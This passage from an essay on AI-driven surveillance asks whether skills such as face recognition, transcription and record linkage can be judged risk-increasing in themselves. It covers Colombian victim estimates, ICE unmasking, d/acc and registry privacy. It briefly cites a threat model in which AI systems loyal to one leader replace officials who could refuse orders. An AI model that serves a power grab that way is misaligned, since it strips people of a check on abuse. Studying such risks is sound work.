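Linkage errors change the estimate. If the software missed 60 of the 300 links, the estimate would rise to 1,250. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a victim's chance of being on the other. If families who trust the church avoid the police, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. The Colombian team used a more flexible model that handles several lists. It sorts victims into hidden groups with different chances of being documented, and assumes independence only within each group.

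The result was 813,707 conflict killings between 1985 and 2018, with a range of 777,852 to 852,756. That is more than twice the number of definite cases in the files.

The estimate was also too high. After Colombia's statistics office published the data in 2023, a state body with access to the original files found that one source had wrongly included indirect victims. Gargiulo, Amado and colleagues (2025), in *Actualización de los datos del proyecto conjunto JEP-CEV-HRDAG*, removed them and cut the estimate for killings by 22%, to roughly 635,000, and the estimate for forced disappearances by 18%, to about 176,000. Both new figures are well below the original ranges, which allowed for uncertainty in the model but not for a mistake in the data.

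Names included by mistake distort the estimate most when they appear on only one list. In the example above, mistakenly adding 100 people to the church list would raise the estimated total by about 167. The new estimate could contain other errors of this kind.

The shares of blame barely changed after the correction. Paramilitaries committed about 46% of the killings, the FARC 23% and state agents 14% (range 10% to 20%). More than half of the documented killings had no perpetrator on file. Among the rest, state agents accounted for only 7%, so anyone who relied on the files alone would have put the state's share at about half the estimate.

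HRDAG's work is also used in court. HRDAG's *Data integration and statistical estimation* describes how the group helped present evidence against the Colombian army on behalf of the families of nine cafeteria workers who disappeared during the 1985 siege of the Palace of Justice. In 2024 the Constitutional Court cited an estimate by HRDAG and the research centre Dejusticia of how many social movement leaders had been killed.

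### What officers say at traffic stops

People can also use speech analysis to scrutinize the police. *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2017) examined how officers in Oakland, California, talked to drivers. Participants rated a sample of officers' remarks for respect, and the researchers built a model that predicted the ratings from the wording. They then applied it to transcripts of 981 traffic stops from April 2014. Colorlines reports that the data covered 245 officers, 36,738 utterances and 183 hours of footage.

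White residents were 57% more likely than Black residents to hear an officer make one of the most respectful remarks, according to Stanford Bio-X. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the officer's race, the severity of the offence, and the location and outcome of the stop, according to Stanford News. The study covers one city in one month, but a complaint about a single rude officer could not have shown this pattern.

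A person could listen to 183 hours of footage in about a month of work, but police forces record far more than that, and most of it goes unwatched. In 2023, Anjalie Field and colleagues, including two members of the Oakland team, adapted speech recognition models to transcribe traffic stops. They reduced the word error rate to 12–13% for officers, but it was 44–49% for the people the officers had stopped, probably in large part because the officer wears the microphone.

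The software is better at checking on the officer than on the driver, which is what a watchdog would want. But the police department holds the footage. The Oakland study was possible because the city gave researchers access to its recordings, and a department that expected to look bad could refuse.

### Naming masked agents

Face search needs no such permission when officials are in the street. Ng reports in *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* that the activist Dominick Skinner and a group of volunteers had identified at least 20 masked ICE agents by September 2025. Skinner, who lives in the Netherlands, takes screenshots from videos of arrests and uses an AI model to generate a guess at the whole face, which he says works if at least 35% of the face is visible. Volunteers then run the picture through PimEyes, which searches online photos for a face, and look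 for matching social media profiles.

Skinner estimates that about 60% of the matches are wrong, and the volunteers check them another way before publishing a name. The weak step is the generated picture, because a model can only invent the hidden part of the face, and the search then looks for someone who resembles the invention. Better face recognition wouldn't recover the missing information. American police have made the same mistake. A 2019 Georgetown Law study found departments searching with altered photos and artists' sketches.

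In January 2026, after a masked ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, people on the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" the agent, and the resulting image spread within hours, as NPR (2026) reported. Social media users attached a name to the image. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, traced the name and likeness to a gun shop owner in Missouri who was not the agent.

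Correct identifications also raise a privacy objection. Skinner publishes only names, but concedes that a name is enough to find an officer's personal data. ICE says that such lists put officers' lives at risk. Anyone can use PimEyes to search for a protester, a former partner or a stranger on a train as easily as for an agent, so a service that helps people watch the police also exposes people who have no public role.

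Defenders of the practice can reply that an arrest is a public act, and that it's hard to complain about an officer you can't name. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, considers face searches with generated images unreliable. But he thinks officers at work should be identifiable, and that the remedy for harassment is to let people remove their addresses from the web. His argument seems right for officers whose faces are visible, but much weaker for masked ones, because searches with generated images often pick the wrong person.

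### Do the two directions balance?

The same skill gives different things to a state and to the people watching it.

| | State agencies | Citizens, journalists and researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Government photo collections with names attached | Photos that people have posted online |
| Speech | Phone calls, through access to the network | Public statements, and footage that agencies release |
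| Records | Tax, travel, court and immigration files | Published or leaked files, and those that a court or peace agreement opens |
| People to watch | Millions of residents | Far fewer officials, whose work leaves records |
| After a match | Stop, detain or deport the person | Publish, sue or campaign |

The gap is very wide for face recognition. The app that ICE agents use draws on more than 1.2 billion images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), and agents have used it on American protesters as well as immigrants. According to a government document that 404 Media found, a version for local police checks a face against more than 250 million records and shows the officer whether to detain the person.

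Because there are fewer officials than members of the public, a search limited to officials' photos would produce fewer false matches. Suppose a force has 20,000 officers and volunteers have a clear photo of each one. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search for someone who isn't in that set would return a wrong officer only about 2% of the time, far less often than in a gallery of millions. But only the force has a complete set of its officers' photos. Volunteers have to search the open web, where millions of other faces can produce false matches, and they may not find the officer at all.

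Officials can also hide their identities more easily than residents can, since ICE agents may wear masks but people cannot refuse an ICE face scan. *Can States Force ICE to Take Off the Masks?* (2026), a law review article, reports that officials say masks protect agents from violence and harassment, while critics say they help agents avoid accountability. Philadelphia passed an ordinance banning most face coverings for law enforcement, but in July 2026 a federal judge blocked the city from enforcing the ban against federal officers, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

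Falling costs are the best reason to expect citizens to catch up. Governments could always hire listeners and clerks, and East Germany hired many, but a small human rights group could hire almost none. Free software may therefore change more for the group than for the state. HRDAG, for example, could not have compared nearly 13 million records by hand. But once everyone can afford the software, the advantage goes to whoever has the most data and the power to act on it, usually the state.

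Governments can also act on the results sooner. An agent with a phone gets an answer during the stop and can use it immediately. Colombia's estimates appeared in 2022, up to 37 years after the killings they cover, and only because a peace agreement had created institutions to request the files. Citizens also need a working press to embarrass an official and a court willing to hear the case to punish one. Where neither exists, the software helps citizens very little, while the government can still use its own tools.

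Record linkage comes closest to helping governments and their critics equally, because a count of victims can damage a government's account of events without naming any officials, and researchers can publish it from abroad. Transcription could help critics more if police had to release body-camera footage. Face search favours governments the most, and the law could increase that advantage. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who has criticised China's surveillance, opposes the public's use of face recognition to identify ICE officers but supports its use by the police. She has introduced a bill that would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct a criminal investigation.

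## Can a skill be marked risk-increasing in itself?

Face search helps governments far more than their critics, while record linkage comes closer to helping both equally. Given differences like these, a research funder could rank skills by how much harm they tend to do and hold back the most harmful, without having to predict who will use them. AI companies might like this policy too, because they know what a model can do long before they know who its customers will be.

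The ten test cases supply an argument against it, which has four steps:

1. A criterion for skills takes no account of the data, the operator or the purpose. If two uses rely on the same skill, they get the same verdict.
2. Live captions and phone-call search rely on the same skill, speech transcription.
3. Live captions are harmless and phone-call search is harmful, so one of the two verdicts is wrong. A criterion that condemns transcription is over-inclusive, and one that clears it is under-inclusive.
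4. The same reasoning applies to faces, gaits and records, so the criterion makes one mistake in each of the four pairs.

Every criterion for skills therefore gets exactly four of the eight paired cases right, the same number as tossing a coin once for each skill.

This pairing argument also applies outside surveillance. *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) describes research on clearing landmines, some of it funded by NATO. In one project, drones film trained honeybees, which gather where the ground holds traces of explosive. The same methods could help farmers get their fields back or help an army clear a path for an attack.

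But the argument only has force when a technology's good and harmful uses are both important. Nielsen gives flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft design as clear cases of technology that reduces risk, and it is hard to think of a harmful use of either that matters nearly as much as the good ones.

Defenders of skill criteria can respond in two ways. They can say that the argument's single skill is really two when described in more detail. This already seems true of the gait pair, because a recognition network learns to ignore the changes in a patient's walk that the doctor wants to see. Or they can accept the mistakes. A funder can delay transcription because they believe the skill does more harm than good overall, without believing that captions are harmful.

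### Three criteria and ten cases

Under the simplest criterion, a skill is risk-increasing if people use it for surveillance. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) shows how broadly this would apply. The study collected more than 19,000 papers from the leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, along with more than 23,000 patents that drew on them, and counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list of surveillance terms. Among papers cited by any patent, the share cited by a surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. In a close reading of 100 papers and 100 patents, 90% described extracting data about people, and only 1% dealt purely with something else.

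The 79% figure may overstate real surveillance. One word is enough to classify a patent as surveillance-related, a citation doesn't prove that any product used the research, and the figure leaves out papers that no patent cited. But the criterion would still fail with a lower figure, because a single wiretap that uses transcription is enough to mark captions as risk-increasing.

A skill could be marked risk-increasing if most of the companies working on it also do surveillance. Garcia and Katirai checked 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, and found documented links to military or surveillance work for 44% of them. The share was 83% among face recognition companies and 79% among companies that collect and label data. These groups are small (the exact face recognition figure, 83.33%, is what five companies out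 of six would give), so one more company could change a skill's classification. The test would still classify face unlock the same way as the protest scan, because both use face recognition.

Under another criterion, a skill is risk-increasing if it favours attack over defence. Buterin defines attack broadly, as acting against other people's interests in ways they feel a need to react to. By that definition, marchers can call a software scan of their protest an attack, while the police can call the same scan a defence of the shops along the route.

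Nielsen's disputed technologies have this problem too. Whether the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack counts as defensive may depend on a country's institutions, its doctrine on using force and how easily it could use the weapons for a first strike. A vaccine protects people, but a government can withhold it from an enemy population. Geoengineering might limit climate change, but the climate scientist Alan Robock has pointed out that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon. Bostrom also warned in 2019 against forms of it that would let individuals alter the climate on their own. In each dispute, the two sides can agree about how the technology works and still disagree about who will control it.

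Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, considers a cruder rule, that a technology is offensive if it lets one group kill another and defensive if it lets them save lives. The withheld vaccine is a counterexample to this rule too. Nielsen often finds it clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, although people who spread misinformation may sincerely believe they are helping. That question is about how a technology is used, so it can't separate one skill from another.

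Buterin admits that any classification will be imperfect. He calls nuclear weapons offence-favouring and nuclear power neutral. Both verdicts are easy to accept, but they are clear only because he judges the bomb and the power station separately, and not the fission they both depend on. A skill such as transcription is more like fission than like either of its uses. Since it damages nothing by itself, the natural verdict under this criterion is that it is neutral and can go ahead.

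Buterin's own criterion, *d/acc*, favours technologies that shift the balance towards defence without handing more power to central authorities. The comparison between states and their critics gives a rough idea of how it would sort the four skills. Face recognition helps the state more than its critics, because the state has the galleries of known faces. Gait recognition needs a city's cameras, so it probably favours the state at least as much. Transcription also favours the state, because few others can tap a phone network. Record linkage helps both sides almost equally, so it gets the benefit of the doubt.

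| Case | Starting judgement | People use the skill for surveillance | The skill favours attack | The skill favours central authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live captions | Harmless | Delay (wrong) | Allow | Delay (wrong) |
| Phone-call search | Harmful | Delay | Allow (wrong) | Delay |
| Face unlock | Harmless | Delay (wrong) | Allow | Delay (wrong) |
| Protest scan | Harmful | Delay | Allow (wrong) | Delay |
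| Gait clinic | Harmless | Delay (wrong) | Allow | Delay (wrong) |
| Masked marchers | Harmful | Delay | Allow (wrong) | Delay |
| Cancer registry | Harmless | Delay (wrong) | Allow | Allow |
| Resident files | Harmful | Delay | Allow (wrong) | Allow (wrong) |
| Suspect photo | Mixed | Delay | Allow | Delay |
| Officer identification | Mixed | Delay | Allow | Delay |

The criterion in the last column is the only one that distinguishes between skills, but it still makes four mistakes in the eight paired cases. It also gives an awkward result in the bottom row, where it delays the tool citizens use to identify police officers because the police have a better version. Citizens who identify officers are checking a central authority, which Buterin wants more of.

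The verdict on transcription in that column is also open to dispute. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025), an informal note on the forum LessWrong, objects that a big group can build everything a small group can and more, so big groups may always have the advantage. If the test is who ends up stronger, nearly everything may therefore fail. If the test is instead whose position improves more, transcription may pass, because it could help a small human rights group more than a state that could always hire listeners. Buterin's short statement of the principle fits both readings.

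This use of d/acc may be unfair, because Buterin offers it mainly as advice about what to build. He wants tools that are "naturally more effective when used to build and to protect", such as air testers and open-source vaccines. Someone who follows this advice can fund those and ignore face recognition without judging it dangerous. That is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it doesn't help a government or an AI company decide whether to withhold transcription.

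### Would finer distinctions help?

If transcription or face recognition is too broad a category, one can divide it and delay only the dangerous part. Three ways to divide it look promising, and lawmakers have tried versions of some of them, as a later section explains.

The best-known criterion allows verification and delays identification. It allows face unlock, which compares a face only with the owner's stored one, and delays the protest scan, which searches a list. It also separates the two uses of gait analysis, because the doctor already knows who the patient is, while the police want to find out who a marcher is. Captions and phone-call search are unaffected because neither has to identify anyone by their body.

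Record linkage does not fit this division. An official who looks for one person's entry in a file of ten million is running an identification search that uses names and birth dates instead of faces. The rule treats the cancer registry and the resident files the same way, delaying both if it covers records and allowing both if it covers only bodily traits.

A similar rule for speech would delay speaker identification, which recognises people by their voices, and allow transcription. It would not stop an agency from searching calls for the name of a banned newspaper, because the search needs only the words and the phone company can tell the agency whose line each call came from. The rule would protect people who borrow a phone or use one registered to somebody else, as a careful dissident might. It could also make captions slightly less useful, because a deaf person at a dinner table needs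 to know when the speaker changes, though not each speaker's name.

The remaining option is to divide the skill by distance. A phone sees its owner's face from half a metre away, whereas IARPA's BRIAR programme works on recognising people from 300 metres or more. A funder could decline to support research on recognition at 300 metres without making anyone's phone worse. Distance separates the two cases in both the face pair and the gait pair, if the police film the marchers from far away. But some of the best-documented surveillance happens close up. ICE agents hold a phone up to a person's face, and London's police vans scan people as they walk past.

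Together, the divisions raise the score from four of the eight paired cases to six. This improvement shows that the pairing argument is weaker than it seems when applied to broad categories such as "face recognition". The divisions do not change the speech and record pairs. They also add some new mistakes, since many phones sort photo albums by face, which is identification against a gallery of family and friends. Exempting photo albums would require a limit on gallery size, which is a property of the system rather than the skill.

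### One embedding, two tasks

Identification and verification may not be separate skills at all. Both compare the distance *d* between embeddings with a threshold *t*. With *x* for the new photo and *g* for a stored one, the two tasks are

verification: is d(x, g) ≤ t?

identification: for which i from 1 to N is d(x, gᵢ) ≤ t?

Anyone who can check whether two photos show the same face can search for a face among *N* photos by repeating the check *N* times with a stricter threshold. If a funder pays only for verification research and a university team publishes a better network as a result, a police force can download the network, run its mugshots through it and have a better search system within a week.

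Developers of surveillance products take an interest in verification research. In 2020, a fairness workshop at a computer vision conference ran a contest to make face verification less biased by gender and skin colour, which attracted 151 participants and more than 1,800 submissions. Garcia and Katirai point out that AnyVision, an Israeli company that sells face recognition to the country's authorities, paid the €2,000 in prizes and helped to label the photos. They suggest that a company whose systems are used to watch Palestinians would want software that works well on people who aren't white. The contest doesn't show that AnyVision used any of the entries, since sponsors also want publicity and recruits, and Garcia and Katirai say that their data cannot establish causes. But any winning method that made verification more accurate would have been useful for identification too.

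One reply to the shared-embedding objection is that a product can separate verification from identification even if the research can't. A phone that stores its owner's embedding in a protected chip, and outputs only "yes" or "no", can't be used to search a crowd. A rule about products could therefore allow verification and delay identification quite effectively, at least for products that nobody can take apart.

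The other reply concerns accuracy. In the earlier example, a search of 12 million faces needed a false match rate about 4,000 times stricter than a phone does. Phone owners gain almost nothing from that extra factor of 4,000, but a national search system needs all of it. So there is a part of face recognition research that serves mainly identification, and a funder could have recognised it in advance from the error rates that researchers were aiming for. (The separation isn't perfect. Errors are more common for some groups of people, and progress at strict thresholds might also help those of them who find it hard to unlock their phones.)

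This reply would have been more useful ten years ago. By 2023, the best system in NIST's tests missed almost nobody at that strict setting when the photos were good. Recognising people in poor footage is still hard, so a funder now has more to hold back if it divides the work by distance than if it separates verification from identification.

### Lions and lambs

Some people expect every attempt of this kind to fail. In his 1955 Fortune essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann called suppressing the most dangerous inventions a "pseudosolution". He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the ...". He saw technology as a neutral means of control that could serve any purpose, and thought that more useful techniques could also destabilise the world more.

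He also had practical reasons. People had tried hard to separate secret military science from open science, and in his experience the separation lasted perhaps five years. He expected a division between useful and harmful subjects to break down within ten years. Rivals would gain by breaking a ban, so it would need a worldwide enforcer, which could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems.

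Much that has happened since 1955 counts against him. Nielsen lists asbestos, leaded fuel, the pesticide DDT and CFC refrigerants as dangerous technologies that people gave up or restricted, and says people are quite good at this even when large profits are involved. He also thinks public opposition has probably stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. Buterin, who doubts that slowing technology down can work forever, concedes that efforts to stop nuclear weapons spreading have succeeded so far. Some technologies also have bottlenecks. The Dutch company ASML has a near monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, which has let the United States restrict China's access to them for years.

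But these examples don't all bear on the same claim. Asbestos harms the people who breathe it no matter who installed it, so nobody had to separate good users from bad ones. Opposition to nuclear power seems to have slowed the whole field, including designs that might have been safe and useful, which is roughly the result von Neumann expected from trying to suppress harmful techniques. Nuclear weapons and advanced chips depend on scarce materials or huge factories that outsiders can watch. Speech recognition has no such bottleneck now that 74 open systems are available to download. Von Neumann's doubt looks too strong as a general law, but it is about right for transcription and record linkage.

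The other answer to von Neumann is that a few years may be enough. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that even von Neumann seemed to think a separation lasting several years was feasible. Those years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society, but only if a safeguard arrives in the meantime. For engineered viruses, that might be better vaccines. For phone-call search, it would probably have to be a law or a court ruling, and a five-year delay does little for people whose government has no intention of passing such a law.

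### Adding up the good and the bad uses

If the good and bad uses of a skill can't be separated, one can still judge them together. One could weight each use, subtract the total harms from the total benefits, and delay the skill if the result is negative. The pairing argument doesn't refute this method, because the result for transcription could be negative even if captions are good.

The numbers below are invented. They describe what might happen if a much better transcription model arrived a year early. One point is the value of a year of better captions to one deaf person.

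| Effect | People affected | Points per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf people get better captions | 10 million | +1 | +10 million |
| Doctors spend less time on notes | 2 million | +0.5 | +1 million |
| Callers censor themselves because a government searches their calls | 50 million | −0.1 | −5 million |
| People go to prison because of a phone call | 10,000 | −w | −10,000 × w |

The total is

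6 million − 10,000 × w

If *w* is 300, the total is +3 million and the funder should speed transcription up. If *w* is 1,000, the total is −4 million and the funder should hold it back. The sign changes at 600, so the decision depends on whether a prison sentence for a phone call is more or less than 600 times as bad as a year without better captions. Reasonable people could answer 100 or 10,000, and no experiment would show which was right.

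The table also leaves out the worst possibility, that better transcription helps make a dictatorship permanent. Suppose the chance of this is one in a million, that the dictatorship would rule a billion people for 100 years, and that each year under it costs each person 100 points. The expected loss is then 10 million points, which makes the total negative even if nobody goes to prison. If the chance is one in 100 million, the loss is only 100,000 points and hardly matters. Nobody can estimate such a probability well enough to tell these two cases apart.

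Clancy made a much more careful calculation of the same kind, about whether speeding up science as a whole is worth the risk of helping people engineer viruses. Leaving aside catastrophes that would end civilisation, the benefits outweigh the risk unless new dangers add more than about 0.15% a year to mortality, and the forecasts he prefers are substantially lower. Once he includes the end of civilisation, the answer depends on whose forecasts he uses. They come from a tournament with 170 participants, half of them specialists and half superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. He calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. If one uses the specialists' figures and values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare, faster science isn't worth the risk in one version of his model.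 With the superforecasters' figures, one would have to value the future enormously to reach that conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but his model can't be used to decide which group's forecasts are right.

The sum isn't always this sensitive to the weights. A table for recognising strangers by their walk would have few positive entries, since clinics would lose very little if that research slowed down. Unless one expects gait recognition to catch many dangerous fugitives, a wide range of weights gives the same negative answer. A weighted sum can therefore classify a skill whose uses are mostly of one kind, but the result for transcription and record linkage depends more on the weights because both have large entries on each side.

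The sum also depends on a forecast of how governments will behave. In a country where judges strictly limit wiretaps, the last two rows of the table would shrink towards zero and the total would be clearly positive, even though the transcription model would not have changed. If the forecast changes after an election, the same skill can go from risk-increasing to beneficial. A funder may still want the forecast, but shouldn't mistake the result for a property of the skill.

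### What if the capability is "mass surveillance"?

One could answer the pairing argument more simply by renaming the capability, putting "mass surveillance" rather than transcription on the list of capabilities to delay. The term covers only monitoring without individual suspicion, so it sorts all eight paired cases correctly. It includes phone-call search, the protest scan, the masked marchers and the resident files, though someone might dispute whether a small enough march counts. It excludes captions, face unlock, the clinic and the cancer registry, as well as the suspect photo.

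Other definitions of surveillance work less well. Kalluri and colleagues start from a broad one, in which surveillance is any gathering of data that someone can connect to other people. That definition covers live captions, because the software collects what identifiable people say, and it covers every cancer registry. Garcia and Katirai choose a narrower definition from the media theorist Christian Fuchs, who limits the word to information gathering that involves "potential or actual harm", coercion or domination. This makes surveillance harmful by definition, so saying that it increases risk adds no information, and someone must still decide which systems involve harm. The word "potential" also makes the definition almost as broad as the neutral one, because nearly any collection of personal data could harm someone.

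The criterion "without individual suspicion" avoids both problems, but only because it describes what an operator does rather than a skill. The software doesn't determine who is monitored or on what grounds. A company deciding whether to train a better speech model can't apply the criterion, because there is no operator or monitored population yet. If the company asks instead whether its model *could* contribute to mass surveillance, the answer is yes for almost any good model, and the pairing argument applies again.

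Sellers could also evade a criterion that relied on how they name or describe their products. Garcia and Katirai found that companies sometimes sell surveillance products under labels such as "smart cities", and that about 30% of the conference sponsors with military or surveillance links did not advertise those links. Kalluri and colleagues found that 11% of the papers and patents they read described their subject in words like "images" or "objects", without making clear whether these included people.

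Contracts are harder to disguise. In 2018, police in the Chinese province of Heilongjiang ordered face recognition covering at least 30 million people. Anyone who read the order could have recognised it as mass surveillance before any cameras were running, whatever the supplier called its software.

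## Can a criterion look at the whole system instead?

The police order from Heilongjiang was easy to judge because it named an operator and the people to be watched. A criterion for whole systems can take such facts into account, so the pairing argument doesn't apply to it. Captions and phone-call search share a skill, but the criterion can classify them differently because different people use the skill on different data.

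Some organisations already sort AI this way. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) keeps an inventory of its AI uses, and Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts* reports that the department rates 55 of the 238 uses as "high-impact". At least 23 involve face matching or something similar. One checks whether the photo in a work permit application is good enough to print, while others search images from the public internet. But the department rates its own uses, so a harmful one may get a lenient rating.

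### Does it replace people who could refuse?

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers, civil servants and workers can work slowly, refuse an order they consider illegitimate, or tell a journalist about it. AI systems loyal to one leader would remove that check. This suggests the criterion that a system increases risk if it replaces people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

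Refusals do sometimes matter. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Record-keepers can refuse too. René Carmille, who ran France's statistics service under the Vichy government, had to process about 110,000 forms on Jews. According to La Jaune et la Rouge (2020), the alumni magazine of Carmille's old engineering school, he stalled for three years, and the work produced only an anonymous and harmless table, still unfinished when the Germans arrested him in 1944. His delays could not protect everyone, because the Paris police had their own card index of Jews and used it for the mass arrests of July 1942. With today's linkage software, one willing operator could process the forms in a few minutes once someone had typed them in.

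A large staff also makes a secret harder to keep. Suppose each person working on an illegal phone-search programme has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year. If *n* people decide independently, the chance that it stays secret for the year is

(1 − 1/10,000)^n

The formula gives about 0.003% for the 104,000 listeners in the earlier example and 99.5% for 50 engineers with a transcription model. Real security services do better than the formula implies, because they hire for loyalty and show each person only a small part of the work. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know they were helping to build a bomb.

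This criterion does well on the ten cases. In the cases of phone-call search, the protest scan, the masked marchers and the resident files, AI does work that would otherwise take listeners, informers or clerks, so the criterion classifies them as concentrating power. It doesn't classify captions, face unlock or the gait clinic that way. It also excludes the volunteers who identify police officers, since they don't replace anyone a ruler relies on.

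A criterion based on the number of workers replaced also covers software that does clerical work. Linking a cancer registry to death records replaces clerks. So does checking tax returns by software, although a ruler needs tax collectors at least as much as eavesdroppers. The replaced workers are also hard to count. No government ever employed 104,000 people to listen to calls, so we have to count the people who would be needed to do the work without the system, and by that standard a web search engine replaces millions of librarians. FedScoop reports that a DHS vendor uses commercial language models to review and categorise incoming tips. A human clerk might have set aside a tip that looked like a neighbour's grudge, but any organisation that receives many messages might want the same software.

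The best reply is to ask who would be safer if the worker refused to do the job. Callers are safer if a wiretap clerk refuses, but nobody is safer if a cancer registry clerk refuses, and cancer research suffers. This test therefore exempts the registry and most office software. It brings back some judgement about harm, but judging one job is easier than judging whether a whole system is good for society.

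The criterion also ranks surveillance below some other uses of AI. A government that uses software to monitor calls still needs people to make arrests. Forethought's scenarios go much further, with robots replacing soldiers, and require AI far more capable than that of 2025.

### Is a cancer registry mass surveillance?

The usual definition of mass surveillance sorts the eight paired cases correctly, but only if a cancer registry doesn't count as monitoring. A more explicit criterion would rule out any system that identifies or profiles people across a population without their consent or individual suspicion, but it would also rule out the registry.

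England's registry adds about 500,000 patients a year, and a legal instruction lets it do so without their informed consent, according to NHS England's *Collecting and keeping patient data safe*. It collects names, addresses, ethnic background, sexual orientation, smoking and drinking habits, and genetic test results, according to NHS England's *NDRS transparency notice*. The registry follows patients' treatment for the rest of their lives and links their records to prescriptions, hospital visits and deaths. It also includes people who are only suspected of having cancer. Apart from the medical purpose, this description could also fit the resident files. Patients can opt out and have their records deleted, but few do. *De novo cancer-related mortality after solid organ transplantation in England* puts the registry's coverage at 98–99% of cases.

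Some people think the verdict is right. medConfidential, a British campaign group, says the registry should rest on consent, and quotes a patient who found it deceitful not to have been told.

But requiring consent can badly damage a registry. *Confidentiality in the cancer registry* (Coleman, Muir and Ménégoz, 1992) describes how reports to Hamburg's registry fell from 10,000 a year to two after a change in the rules on sharing data made doctors afraid of legal trouble. Hamburg later let doctors report patients who agreed, and 98% of those they asked did. But doctors never asked many others, including patients who were confused, dying or unaware of their diagnosis, so the registry lost a group that differed from the rest. Opt-outs can cause similar problems. *NHS national data opt-outs* found that 1.3 million people in England opted out of sharing their health data within about a month in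 2021, after the government proposed a central database of family doctors' records. The share of people who had opted out rose from 2.77% to 4.97%, and the increase varied by age and sex.

A better way to save the criterion might be to condemn only systems that profile a population *and* lead to decisions about the people in it. Finland's registry doesn't require consent either, but the law prevents government agencies from using its files to make decisions about individuals. The narrower criterion would therefore allow the Finnish registry but still condemn the systems in the cases of phone-call search, the protest scan, the masked marchers and the resident files.

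The amendment has drawbacks. Coleman and colleagues mention French researchers who identified 30,000 people at risk of a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness, but could not legally warn them. A criterion that discourages decisions about individuals would discourage such warnings, along with Lewisham Council's use of linked records to find families eligible for free school meals. Limiting the criterion to decisions *against* people's interests would fix both cases, but someone would then have to judge those interests, and the police may say that scanning a protest protects everyone in the area.

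The rule in Finland also depends on the government keeping it. East Germany had the Stasi, and it also ran Europe's largest cancer registry, which covered 17 million people. Coleman and colleagues, writing on behalf of the registries' own association, say that no registry has ever breached confidentiality. If they are right, the record is impressive.

The criterion works best at separating two systems that share data. At American airports, a face check compares travellers with government photos. Citizens can decline, and if they consent, the government keeps the new photo only until it has verified who they are. Mobile Fortify, the app that immigration agents use in the street, searches some of the same records. But Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* reports that there is no meaningful limit on whom agents scan, or where. A lawsuit alleges that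 agents have used the app more than 100,000 times.

Outsiders often lack the facts to apply the criterion. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* quotes Clare Garvie, of New York University's Policing Project, who could not tell whether local police need any suspicion to scan a face with their version of the app. The likely users are officers in a programme that includes about 1,300 police agencies. The homeland security secretary has confirmed that the department identified people at protests in Oregon who later turned up at protests in New Jersey.

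### Can anyone else get the data?

A system could fail a criterion if its effect depends on data that only its holder can get. Anyone can caption a conversation, for example, but transcribing the calls on a whole phone network requires a tap that only a state can order. Forethought raises a similar concern about exclusive access to software in its work on coups. If one small group has exclusive access to the most capable AI, nobody can keep that group in check, so Forethought recommends sharing powerful capabilities widely. That won't help much with surveillance where the software is already free and the data is scarce, because a better transcription model doesn't let citizens hear the interior minister's calls.

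404 Media's *‘FuckLAPD.com’ Lets Anyone Use Facial Recognition to Instantly Identify Cops* describes a site by the artist Kyle McDonald that matches a photo against more than 9,000 headshots of Los Angeles police officers, obtained through public records requests. The comparison runs on the user's device. The police department's policy limits its face searches to internal databases such as mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Police, federal video surveillance of anti-ICE protests in Los Angeles raise alarms*. The police search fails the criterion because only the police have the gallery, while McDonald's site passes because anyone can request the headshots. People who favour Brin's two-way transparency will probably agree with both results. McDonald also built a tool for identifying immigration agents, but its data is out of date, according to 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial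 Recognition App to Identify People*, and better face recognition wouldn't fix that.

The police could satisfy this criterion by publishing the mugshots they hold. The passport office could also satisfy it by publishing every citizen's photo. Anyone could then identify any stranger on a train. Power would be less concentrated, but stalking would be easier. A defender of the criterion can accept this and say that privacy needs a separate test.

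Clearview AI, an American company that sells face search to police, is a harder case. Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* says the company claims to hold more than 70 billion photos, many of them scraped from social media. In principle, others could collect the same pictures. If they count as available to everyone, a protest scan that uses Clearview passes. It would be sensible to count data as exclusive if ordinary people can't afford to gather it, but then someone has to decide how high that cost must be.

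The criterion makes its worst mistakes in medicine. Only the gait clinic has the earlier recordings it compares a patient's walk with, and only the registry has the cancer records. Hospitals keep such data confidential to protect patients, so the criterion counts confidentiality as a sign of danger. One repair is to count only data that people can neither withhold nor withdraw. A patient can refuse the clinic's camera, and in England can opt out of the cancer registry, but callers can't opt out of a wiretap. The repair works less well in countries whose registries allow no opt-out.

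### What limits surveillance today?

The studies of Chinese cities suggest that cameras did little to reduce unrest until police could also recognise the people they filmed. A new technology matters most when it removes whatever currently limits surveillance. A fourth criterion classifies a system as concentrating power if it removes such a limit.

The idea is easiest to see with phone calls. Roughly,

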